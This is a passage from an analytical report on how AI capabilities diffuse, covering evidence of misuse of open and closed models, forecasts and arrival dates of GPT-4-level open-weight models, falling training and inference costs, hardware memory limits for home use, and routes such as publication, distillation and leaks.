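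Even a detailed investigation of an attack may not show whether AI was involved. The security company Sophos (2026) describes one case as unusual because the attackers left their development framework on a device that its staff could examine. It says that in many incidents AI assistance leaves no visible sign in the data security companies collect, so such attacks are probably more common than these companies can prove.

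A little arithmetic shows how much this could distort the picture:

true ratio of open to closed cases = recorded ratio × (chance that a closed case comes to light ÷ chance that an open case does)

Counting published cases can't settle which kind of model malicious users prefer, because closed-model cases may be more likely to come to light. Suppose that published reports contained one open-model case for every ten closed-model ones. If closed-model cases were 30 times as likely to come to light, there would be three actual open-model cases for every closed-model one. If they were only five times as likely, closed-model cases would outnumber open-model ones by two to one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real ones.

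The organizations that publish these reports also have their own interests. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers of open-weight models. When they report banning users, they advertise the value of supervision, but they also reveal that criminals use their products. American agencies may scrutinize Chinese models more closely than American ones.

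Details can also change when an incident is retold. The FBI's alert says that hackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems in one attack through a supplier, but the text reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins".

### Which misuse goes with which models?

The evidence linking misuse to open models is strongest for illegal images, because offenders discuss and share their methods. The evidence for automated hacking is also good, at least since autumn 2026. But most of the hacking evidence shows attackers choosing cheap models that seldom refuse, and very little shows them running those models privately. A good deal of the recorded misuse of open models therefore passes through hosts and resellers. This matters for policy because these companies can keep logs and close accounts if the law or their reputation gives them a reason to.

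Closed models account for most of the documented cases of state hackers and criminals getting help with individual tasks such as writing malware. That may be partly because providers can see misuse of closed models most clearly. For propaganda, the best evidence also comes from providers' bans, which don't show whether other operations have moved to models of their own, as Musser predicted.

Evidence is scarcest for fraud and terrorism. A person who drafts a romance scam with a model on a home computer sends the victim only ordinary messages, and one who asks a private model about weapons may leave no evidence except on that computer. Wells found that terrorists have been relatively slow to adopt generative AI, which is some reason to think there are few hidden cases. But even if there were many, they would probably go unreported until police examined someone's computer.

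## What was forecast about GPT-4-level open models, and when did they arrive?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, forecasts of when a downloadable model would match it could start from the history of GPT-3. Ben Cottier had recently studied that history in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind, a Google lab, had a better model called Gopher within seven months, but kept it closed. Outsiders first got the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 after 23 months, when Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022.

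Meta's OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3, cost much less than the original. Cottier estimates that the compute for the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3, with a 90% confidence interval from $5 million to $33 million, and about $1.7 million for OPT-175B. With failed attempts and preliminary experiments included, the totals are roughly $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11.

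Even at the lower price, very few organisations could build a model comparable to GPT-3. Compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 appeared, the only developers of comparable models were AI companies with more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a state. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 and failed. Running a finished model was much easier. BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download, produced 150 million words a day for about $240 in computing.

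The 23-month gap may be too short, because Meta made researchers apply for OPT-175B's weights. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

GPT-2 had spread much faster. *Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023) recounts how OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. By August, two master's students with no experience of language modelling had released a working copy, using about $50,000 of compute that Google paid for. The wait had grown from six months to about two years as models became more expensive, and GPT-4 was more expensive still. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, around 50 times what Meta used for OPT-175B. Someone who simply extended the trend would have expected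 a wait of well over two years.

### Expectations in 2023

Huang, writing in August 2023, leaned somewhat toward this view. Open developers had consistently trailed closed ones, the compute barrier was growing, and it was unclear whether that barrier would keep a truly dangerous model from being released. But Huang also noted that much depended on Meta, which had far more money than anyone else publishing weights. If Meta paid for a GPT-4-sized training run and released the weights, the barrier would matter much less.

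Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, expected a shorter wait. They wrote that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one to two years, even when the original model is closed. Counting from GPT-4's release, that would be between March 2024 and March 2025. They also listed five examples of how quickly AI capabilities had spread.

| Original | What happened next | Time |
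|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which makes pictures of faces | Nvidia published its own model | Immediate |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | Outside researchers released a similar model, OpenFold | About 2 years |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind built Gopher | About 7 months |
| Meta's LLaMA | Users who had research access posted the weights online | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers built an imitation, Alpaca, for under $600 | About 3 months |

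The examples describe different kinds of events, and the paper warns that they may not be typical. Gopher was closed, so the public could not download it. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, which does not mean it matched ChatGPT. Only OpenFold is a clear case of outsiders reproducing a closed model and releasing the result, and it took the longest.

Some people who worried about open models still thought the early end of this range was too soon. In late 2023, one person working in biosecurity wrote that a GPT-4-level Llama 3 was unlikely in 2024, but that very good public models would probably follow within a few years. The same person thought GPT-5 was more likely than not to appear in 2024.

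### The forecasting sites

Metaculus is a website that collects and combines its users' probability forecasts. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable...* (2023) opened on September 28, 2023, and asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 2025. The answer was yes as of July 23, 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The 108 forecasters finished at 99%, but that figure shows very little foresight because they could keep updating until the answer was nearly certain. The same is true of Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, which had a 2027 deadline and also ended at 99%.

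Prices on Manifold, where people bet play money, are more informative because some of them survive from before the outcome. Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* appeared beside a list of related markets, with these prices:

- 12% that an open model would be as good as GPT-4 by June 2024
- 83% that one would match or beat it by the end of 2024
- 31% that a model as capable as GPT-4 would run on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, by March 2025

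The prices are undated but probably come from the first half of 2024, since traders still gave the June deadline a small chance. If the first two markets used the same definition of GPT-4's level, their prices imply about a 71% chance that an open model would reach it in the second half of the year. At some point, traders in the main Manifold market also favored that period, giving it 88% and 2025 only 6%. The forecast was good but late, and it doesn't show what traders believed in the spring of 2023, when a warning would have been most useful.

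On October 10, 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, asked Metaculus users the harder question of whether an open model would be at the frontier, which keeps moving. The question resolved no for 2024 and yes for 2025. An earlier copy of it on Metaculus, apparently from December 2024, shows what seem to be community forecasts of 15% for 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. If that date is right, forecasters gave the correct answer for 2025 a 15% chance only weeks before January 1. By October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for 2026 had risen to 64%, and that part of the question was annulled the same month.

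The yes for 2025 is debatable. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's o1 scored 140.6 in December 2024 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.3. Counting DeepSeek-V3, or anything weaker, as a frontier model requires a looser definition than the best performance available. So the 15% may partly reflect a stricter reading of the question, not only a low opinion of open models.

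### When GPT-4's level arrived

GPT-4-level open models are usually said to have arrived on July 23, 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B, about 16 months after GPT-4 by Epoch AI's dates. In Epoch AI's own tests, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with 33% for GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also names it as the model that caught up with GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, after more than a year.

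Other open-weight models had some claim to have got there first. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B tied with GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, and a day later Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 38%. These scores are noisy, though, and a lead of five points could easily be luck. A rough check is to divide the lead by its standard error:

lead ÷ √(error₁² + error₂²)

For Llama 3 70B, this is 5 ÷ √(3.3² + 3.7²), or about 1, which is weak evidence that it was really better. DeepSeek-V2, released on May 7, scored 42%, and the same calculation gives about 2.3, which is fairly convincing. For Llama 3.1 405B, the result is about 4.

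GPQA Diamond is a poor test of whether a model matches GPT-4. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and GPT-4 did only slightly better than that. A model could therefore match GPT-4's score and still be worse at most of what people used GPT-4 for. Epoch AI's index is a better measure because it draws on many tests. GPT-4 scores 122.1 on the index, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had passed it by June 7, 2024, with a score of 125.5. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.1.

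Human judgement gives a similar date. On the website LMArena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1,275 and Google's Gemma 2 27B, released on June 24, 2024, at 1,286. With an 11-point lead, voters would prefer Gemma's answer about 52% of the time, so the two models are effectively tied. Epoch AI's list of open models includes only small ones, so larger ones may have reached GPT-4's rating sooner.

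Gemma is the more surprising case because it needs so little hardware. It fits on one top-of-the-line gaming card. Compressing its 27 billion weights to four bits each, perhaps with some loss of quality, reduces it to about 13.5 GB, so it also fits on the 24 GB card in the Manifold market. It scores 122.9 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above GPT-4. By these measures, a GPT-4-level model for a gaming computer arrived a month before the giant Llama, which needs a rack of expensive chips.

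| Criterion | GPT-4 | Open-weight model | Released | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, a tie | 33% | Mixtral 8x22B, 33% | April 17, 2024 | 13 |
| GPQA Diamond, a fairly clear lead | 33% | DeepSeek-V2, 42% | May 7, 2024 | 14 |
| Epoch AI's index | 122.1 | Qwen2-72B, 125.5 | June 7, 2024 | 15 |
| Human votes, on one graphics card | 1,275 | Gemma 2 27B, 1,286 | June 24, 2024 | 15 |
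| Large lead on both GPQA Diamond and the index | 33% and 122.1 | Llama 3.1 405B, 51% and 128.1 | July 23, 2024 | 16 |

The small models' results deserve some suspicion. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so these models may become useful in practice later than their scores suggest. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, released in April 2024, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 31% for GPT-4 on the same list. But its LMArena rating was 1,201, which means people would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time. Gemma did well on both GPQA Diamond and LMArena.

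### Which GPT-4?

Manifold traders noticed early that "GPT-4" could mean more than one version. The market *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* used AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of chatbots' answers, and allowed a gap of 1% in win rate. One trader commented, "Which GPT-4?" Another thought that Nvidia's Nemotron, an open-weight model from June 2024, should settle the question if it meant the original GPT-4. A separate market specified the November 2023 version, which was harder to match.

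Three models called GPT-4 could each honestly serve as the baseline, and the choice greatly changes the measured lag. On GPQA Diamond, the June 2023 GPT-4 scored 33%, the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo 43%, and the May 2024 GPT-4o 49%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%, so it at least matched all three. It came out 16 months after the original GPT-4, about eight and a half months after GPT-4 Turbo, and just over two months after GPT-4o.

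GPT-4o had a larger lead on other tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) averaged scores from four tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, adjusting each for difficulty. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o with 94.1 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Cloutier and colleagues also write that Llama closed the era's original gap in July, but they name the closed model at the start of that gap as GPT-3.5 Turbo in one place and GPT-4 in another, so their article doesn't help much in dating when an open model matched GPT-4 itself.

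Epoch AI's figures all use the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while the definition used here and the main Metaculus question refer to the original March version. If the March version was slightly better or worse, the close results could shift by weeks or disappear. Llama 3.1 405B's lead is probably too large for this to matter. A model that matches GPT-4 on text may still not match it on images.

Benchmark scores can also mislead when a model's training data contains the test questions. Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* set the bar at 86.4%, the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. A commenter pointed out that a model with only 13 billion weights had technically passed already because it had been trained on the test questions. A score achieved through memorisation doesn't show when the ability to answer new questions becomes freely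 available.

The market's author also said that open weights should include those a developer shared only with researchers and those hackers stole and posted online, because the question was about "malicious use and proliferation potential". Daniel Kokotajlo, who ran a similar market, agreed that the two markets were then practically the same. This definition seems right if the concern is misuse, though for someone working alone at home, Gemma's arrival mattered more than Llama 3.1 405B's.

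The starting date is also debatable. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Llama 3.1 405B came out over 23 months after that training ended, which is a fairer measure of how long OpenAI had to prepare for a freely available equivalent than the 16 months everyone else had.

### Who was right?

The range of one to two years given by Anderljung and colleagues was right for every row of the arrival table. The range was wide and also covered closed models, but it was more accurate than a forecast based on GPT-3 would have been. Repeating GPT-3's 23-month lag would have meant an arrival in February 2025, seven months after Llama 3.1 405B and ten months after the first tie. Extending the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have been even less accurate.

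The biosecurity worker expected open models to advance more slowly than they did, and closed models to advance faster. A GPT-4-level Llama 3 arrived in 2024, but GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025. The gap between open and closed models narrowed in 2024, when some people had expected it to widen.

Whether Manifold's 12% for June 2024 was too low depends on the criterion. If Llama 3.1 405B was the first real match, traders were right to bet against June, but only by a few weeks. By Epoch AI's index, Qwen2-72B had already passed GPT-4 early that month. The 31% for a single RTX 4090 looks too low by either the index or human votes, since Gemma arrived nine months before the deadline. Manifold's 37% for running a GPT-4-level model on a portable device by 2027 also looks too low. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, released in August 2025, runs in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have, and scored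 62% on GPQA Diamond with an LMArena rating of 1,330. Forecasters seem to have been better at predicting when a big company would release a big model than how small a good model could get.

Huang was right that Meta's decisions would matter a great deal. Compute was a real barrier for Llama 3.1 405B, the open model most people name as GPT-4-level. Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But other developers had already reached that level with much less compute. Google trained Gemma 2 27B with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, and DeepSeek trained V2 with about a twentieth.

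## Why does the same capability become cheaper to build and to run?

Google and DeepSeek could match GPT-4 with so little compute because AI developers had learned to get more out of each operation. Chips were also doing more work per dollar. Both kinds of progress help the leading companies too, so an old capability can spread to more people while the frontier moves further away from them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of both effects.

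### From money to performance

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on training compute. A function f_h, which depends on the price and quality of chips, converts the money into a number of operations, b:

b = f_h(i)

Another function, f_a, depends on the developer's methods and converts those operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(b)

Putting the two together gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. The abilities that come with a given level of performance are harder to predict, and a new one may appear suddenly.

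Both functions improve over time, so the same investment (i) gives higher performance (p) each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A developer can also reach the same performance with a smaller investment, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues don't assume any particular shape for the functions, so this example uses some invented numbers to illustrate the effects. It assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds one point of performance. Operations per dollar double every two years (a factor of 1.4 a year), as they roughly have for AI chips, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance sixfold each year. A dollar then buys about 8.5 times as much effective compute each year, which adds 0.93 points. The example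 also assumes that $100 million, the top of the reported range for GPT-4's training cost, buys 8 points at the start.

| Years later | Cost of 8 points | What $100 million buys | What $10 million buys | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | $11.8 million | 8.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | $1.4 million | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 3 | $163,000 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

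The cost column shows the access effect, and the three columns to its right show the performance effect. After three years, someone with $1 million can easily beat the original model, but the developer with $100 million is still two points ahead of them. The time it takes a poorer developer to catch up with what a richer one can do today is

lag in years = log(richer budget ÷ poorer budget) ÷ log(yearly gain per dollar)

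With a tenth of the money, the lag is 13 months. With a hundredth, it's 26 months.

### What changes the lag

Leaders also increase their spending over time. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so training budgets may be growing at a different rate. If the leader in the example triples its budget every year while the follower stays at $10 million, the lag grows by about six months each year. But open-weight models trail by less now than they did in 2024, so their developers must also be spending more, or getting help that the example leaves out, such as distillation from the leaders' models.

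Secret methods also lengthen the lag. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and Pilz and colleagues think that new methods increasingly spread through leaks, staff changing jobs and other people having the same idea. If the leader has a secret method that makes its compute three times as effective, the $10 million follower falls another six months behind. Unlike yearly budget increases, a single method adds this delay only once, and the delay disappears when followers learn the method.

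A performance ceiling has the opposite effect. Suppose points above 9 add no benefit for some task. The leader reaches 9 points after 13 months and the $10 million developer after 26, and from then on they are equally good at the task. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve it. Some misuse, such as writing scam emails, probably has a similar ceiling.

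The biggest departure from the model is the release of weights. The basic version assumes that people can use only what they train themselves, so someone with $10,000 would wait more than four years for the capability that $100 million buys today. Once a developer publishes the weights, that person can download them the same day. How long everyone else waits therefore depends on the budget of the richest developer willing to publish.

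The access effect still matters here because it increases the number of developers who could release a model. Suppose each developer able to build a model has an independent 10% chance of releasing it. With three such developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 27%. With twenty, it is 88%. Because the number of capable developers grows every year, a government or company that wants to keep a capability closed has to persuade more of them not to release it.

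### Six times or sixty?

The example used Epoch AI's estimate that better methods cut the necessary compute sixfold a year. There is also an argument for a cut of about 60-fold. Combined with the 1.4-fold hardware gain, that would shorten the lag for a developer with a tenth of the leader's money from 13 months to about 6, leaving much less time to prepare.

Epoch AI's method starts from a formula much like the one in the example:

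capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here b measures the quality of a developer's methods, not operations as before, and k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the methods unchanged. The researchers estimated k from 12 models in Meta's Llama families, where Meta had trained several sizes in a similar way. They then held k fixed to calculate b for other models and see how fast it rose.

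The result is very sensitive to k. If the true value of k were half as large, the same rise in b would mean that the compute needed falls by a factor of 36 each year instead of six. If k were twice as large, the factor would be about 2.4. The evidence for k is thin, since it comes from three model families made by one company.

The estimate of 60 times a year doesn't use the formula. It starts with a level of capability, such as 20 points on an index of ten tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. The first model to reach that level is identified, followed by later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. A line through these record-holders shows how fast the compute fell. Repeating this for levels from 5 to 45 points, on models from 2023 to 2025, gives an average of 57 times a year when the results are combined with some subjective weights, but the median is only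 16.

Much of that difference comes from the 45-point level, where the line implies that the compute required falls about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated total of roughly a tenth as much. The gap arose because Grok 3 was an inefficient model to start from, not because anyone discovered a tenfold improvement that week. Leaving out the 45-point level lowers the average from 57 to about 25.

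There are other reasons to think 60 is too high. The method always picks the model with the lowest compute estimate, so it tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. Later models have had more chance to train on the test questions. Many of them are also reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. This improves their results without much more training, but makes each answer more expensive. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with a tenth of the training compute but cost more to use because it wrote so much more.

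The two numbers also measure slightly different things. Epoch AI wanted to measure how much the methods had improved, so it left out models that it knew to be distilled. The other approach counts anything that helps a latecomer, including distillation and knowing that the capability is achievable. That broader measure is the right one for the spread of capability. When Epoch AI tried a similar direct comparison, it got a median factor of about 10 per year, with individual results from 2 to 400. The person who calculated the figure of 60 expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, and a critic's forecast worked out at 13. So informed people seem to disagree by a factor of two or three rather than ten.

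As a check, the table applies several yearly rates to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, over the three years to March 2026. The dollar figures assume a rented chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for $2 an hour, and they leave out the cost of staff, data and failed attempts.

| Yearly fall | Compute after three years | Cost of the final training run |
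|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $29 million |
| 6 times | 9.7 × 10²² | $135,000 |
| 16 times | 5.1 × 10²¹ | $7,100 |
| 60 times | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | $135 |

It is very hard to believe that anyone could have trained a GPT-4-level model from scratch for $135. That sum buys about as much compute as DeepMind used for AlphaFold, a specialised protein model that Pilz and colleagues put at 10²⁰ operations. The models that caught up with GPT-4 in 2024 suggest that the compute required fell by less than 60-fold a year. Gemma 2 27B took a tenth of GPT-4's compute after 15 months, which is a 6.3-fold reduction a year. DeepSeek-V2 took a twentieth after 14 months, or 13-fold a year, though the claim that it matched GPT-4 rests on a single test. Even the method that produced the 60-fold figure gives only 8.6-fold a year at the 20-point level, the level closest to GPT-4's score.

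The cost of training a model to GPT-4's level seems to fall by a factor of about 6 to 13 a year. At those rates, the final training run would have cost between $13,000 and $135,000 by March 2026. A university department or a criminal group could afford that, though either would also need good data and people who know how to train models.

These figures count operations, so they leave out savings from running the same operations at lower cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes optimisations of this kind, which reduce the time fast chips sit idle or make better use of a particular machine. Their savings are limited because a chip can't be used beyond its full capacity.

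### What it costs to run a model

A model is trained once, but users pay for every answer. An answer costs roughly the price per token times the number of tokens. In recent years, the price per token has fallen while the number of tokens per answer has risen.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token any company charged, then compared models with similar scores between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On a test of real programming tasks, the estimate was 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the price may not have fallen at all.

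They then tried to separate the causes. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The fall in open-weight prices therefore reflects technical progress, and if prices across all models fall faster, the difference suggests shrinking profit margins. Dividing the decline in open-weight prices by the improvement in chips leaves the part due to better methods.

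| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| From better methods | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| From competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

A person who runs a model privately benefits from better methods and hardware, which cut costs by a factor of about 4.6 a year on either test, but not from OpenAI or Google accepting a smaller profit or from subsidized prices. One reader of Epoch AI's later study objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' money accounts for part of the fall in prices. That is a fair objection to using list prices to measure technological progress, and another reason to prefer the open-weight figures here.

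Epoch AI has published estimates of faster price declines. An earlier one found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, and by factors of 9 to 900 for other tests and performance levels. But it used prices per token, which don't account for the extra tokens that newer models need. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) instead tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year.

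*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Price declines slow as a capability level ages. The price falls by a factor of 75 a year when the level is new, but by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge extra at first for something nobody else offers. GPT-4-level capability is well past its fastest price declines, so assuming a 13-fold drop every year since 2023 would probably exaggerate how cheap it has become.

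*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline than Roodman does, based on 21,024 posted prices across the market. Adjusted for quality, prices only about halved each year, and the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used up the savings. The results probably differ mainly because Roodman follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that will do, while Zhu describes the market as a whole. Zhu's index also depends heavily on which tests it includes. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by two-thirds.

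An attacker with a fixed task and no loyalty to any supplier is more like Roodman's buyer. But a program can't immediately check whether a break-in or a long fraud has succeeded, as it can with the answer to a benchmark question. Failed attempts and human checking also cost money, and there's no reason to expect those costs to fall 13-fold a year.

Meanwhile, using the best model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the model with the highest score on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers built bigger models and let them reason for longer. A new ability may therefore be too expensive for many people even after an open-weight model has it. If a task costs $1,000 when an open-weight model can first do it, and the price falls fivefold a year, it costs $200 after one year and $40 after two.

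Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the 13-fold fall in price makes open models less of a threat, since the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper at every level. That makes sense as a point about business, but lower prices won't win over people who choose open-weight models to avoid being watched. A cheap enough closed model might still bring a few attackers of the kind who used Artex with DeepSeek back to a service that can ban them, since the FBI listed price among the attractions.

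### Fitting a model into memory

Someone who wants to run a model at home has to fit it into the computer's memory, and ideally into the graphics card's own memory, which is much faster. The minimum is easy to calculate:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers usually train with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight. Users can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save space, though this reduces quality somewhat. The loss seems tolerable, since OpenAI distributes its larger gpt-oss model in a file that averages about 4.5 bits per weight.

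| Bits per weight | 32 billion weights | 2.8 trillion weights (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 GB | 5,600 GB |
| 8 | 32 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 4 | 16 GB | 1,400 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. A model with 32 billion weights needs 64 GB at 16 bits per weight, twice what the card has. At 8 bits, the weights fill the card, leaving no room for the text the model is working on. At 4 bits, the model fits comfortably. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 44 of these cards at 4 bits, about $110,000 at $2,500 each, and a way to connect them.

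Speed is another limit. To produce each token, the card has to read every weight the model uses for it. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB a second, so a 16 GB model that uses all its weights can produce at most about 110 tokens a second for a single user. A job that takes a million tokens would run for at least two and a half hours, which is slow for a business but manageable for a patient person. Models that use only some of their weights for each token run faster, but all the weights still have to fit in the card's memory unless the user keeps some in ordinary memory or on disk, which is much slower.

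Small models have become much better partly because developers now train them on far more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights a model uses times the number of tokens it trains on, so a developer can halve the weights, double the text and pay about the same. The resulting model may be slightly worse than the best one possible on that budget, but running it takes half the memory and half the computing per token. According to Epoch AI, the amount of training text per weight in open-weight models grew about threefold a year from 2022 to 2025. Recent models had 20 times the ratio that Chinchilla, a well-known 2022 study, recommended for getting the most out of a training budget.

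Memory requirements have fallen greatly since GPT-4. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. At 16 bits per weight, a model of that size would need 3,600 GB of memory, compared with 54 GB for Gemma 2 27B.

### How far behind is a gaming card?

Anyone avoiding all supervision is limited to the best model that fits on their own machine. Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate puts the lag for a single top gaming card at 6 to 12 months. The rows below use Epoch AI's data to show where that range comes from. Each pairs a closed model that held the record on some measure when it came out with the first model in Epoch AI's list that matched it and runs on a gaming card.

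| Measure | Closed model | Model for one gaming card | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 77% | Qwen3 30B-A3B, April 2025: 78% | 6 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, May 2024: 49% | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024: 56% | 6½ |
| Artificial Analysis's index | o1, December 2024: 52 | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, July 2025: 53 | 8 |
| Human votes on LMArena | GPT-4o, May 2024: 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025: 1,363 | 10 |

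The lag is longest when people judge the answers, which fits Epoch AI's warning about small models' benchmark scores. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, an extreme case, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, nearly twice GPT-4's score, though at 4 bits per weight it would take up only about 2 GB, small enough for a phone. By contrast, voters preferred Gemma 3 27B to GPT-4o even though it scored lower on GPQA Diamond, at 43% to GPT-4o's 49%.

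None of these measures covers long tasks, such as a break-in with dozens of steps, where small weaknesses add up. The estimated lag of six to twelve months is therefore probably too short for misuse that requires an agent and about right for misuse that requires only a few good answers.

Epoch AI hasn't published a newer version of this estimate, although it has since updated its figures for open-weight models of any size several times. Since August 2025, the best models have come to depend more on long reasoning and on keeping track of large amounts of text, both of which are hard to do on a card with 32 GB of memory. That would lengthen the lag, but better training methods and distillation have continued to improve small models, which would shorten it. Until somebody repeats the measurement with current models, a year is a safer guess than six months for the lag in what a person can run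 unmonitored at home, but anyone planning defences should allow for a shorter one.

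## Who releases open weights, and how much do they owe to closed models?

Cheaper training lets more companies build a strong model, but one of them still has to release its weights. For several years that company was usually Meta. By February 2026, the open-weight models that people compared with the best closed ones all came from China, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the Olmo family of open models. American officials say the Chinese companies got so close mainly by training on the answers of closed American models. Better protection of closed models would lengthen preparation time if the officials are right, but would make little difference if they are wrong.

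### How capability spreads

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A developer releases weights or describes its methods | Moonshot put K3.1 Pro's weights online in November 2026 |
| Replication | Others rebuild a known result themselves | Meta released its copy of GPT-3 in May 2022 |
| Small improvements | Developers refine methods that everyone knows | Moonshot improved its model design for K3 in July 2026 |
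| Distillation | A developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs | Stanford researchers built Alpaca from an OpenAI model's answers in March 2023 |
| Leaks | Someone with permission to use the weights passes them on | Users with research access posted Meta's LLaMA online in March 2023 |
| Theft | An outsider breaks in and takes the weights | No confirmed public case as of December 2025 |

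Publishing or leaking a model's weights makes the model available to everyone at once. Replication, small improvements and distillation only help a developer train a new model, which the developer may keep closed. Someone who steals weights may also keep them private.

Most models draw on several of these routes. In late 2024, researchers described Gated Delta Networks, a design that helps a model handle long texts with less computation. Lambert noted in Interconnects that by mid-2026 Moonshot was using a similar design in K3, and that Alibaba and Nvidia had adopted related ones. Moonshot estimates that its design changes and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2.

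Open developers also learn from closed models without copying any text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, with developing modern language models and reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1 how well reasoning models could do on hard problems. Other developers then knew what to try, and OpenAI could not have prevented this by blocking suspicious accounts. DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

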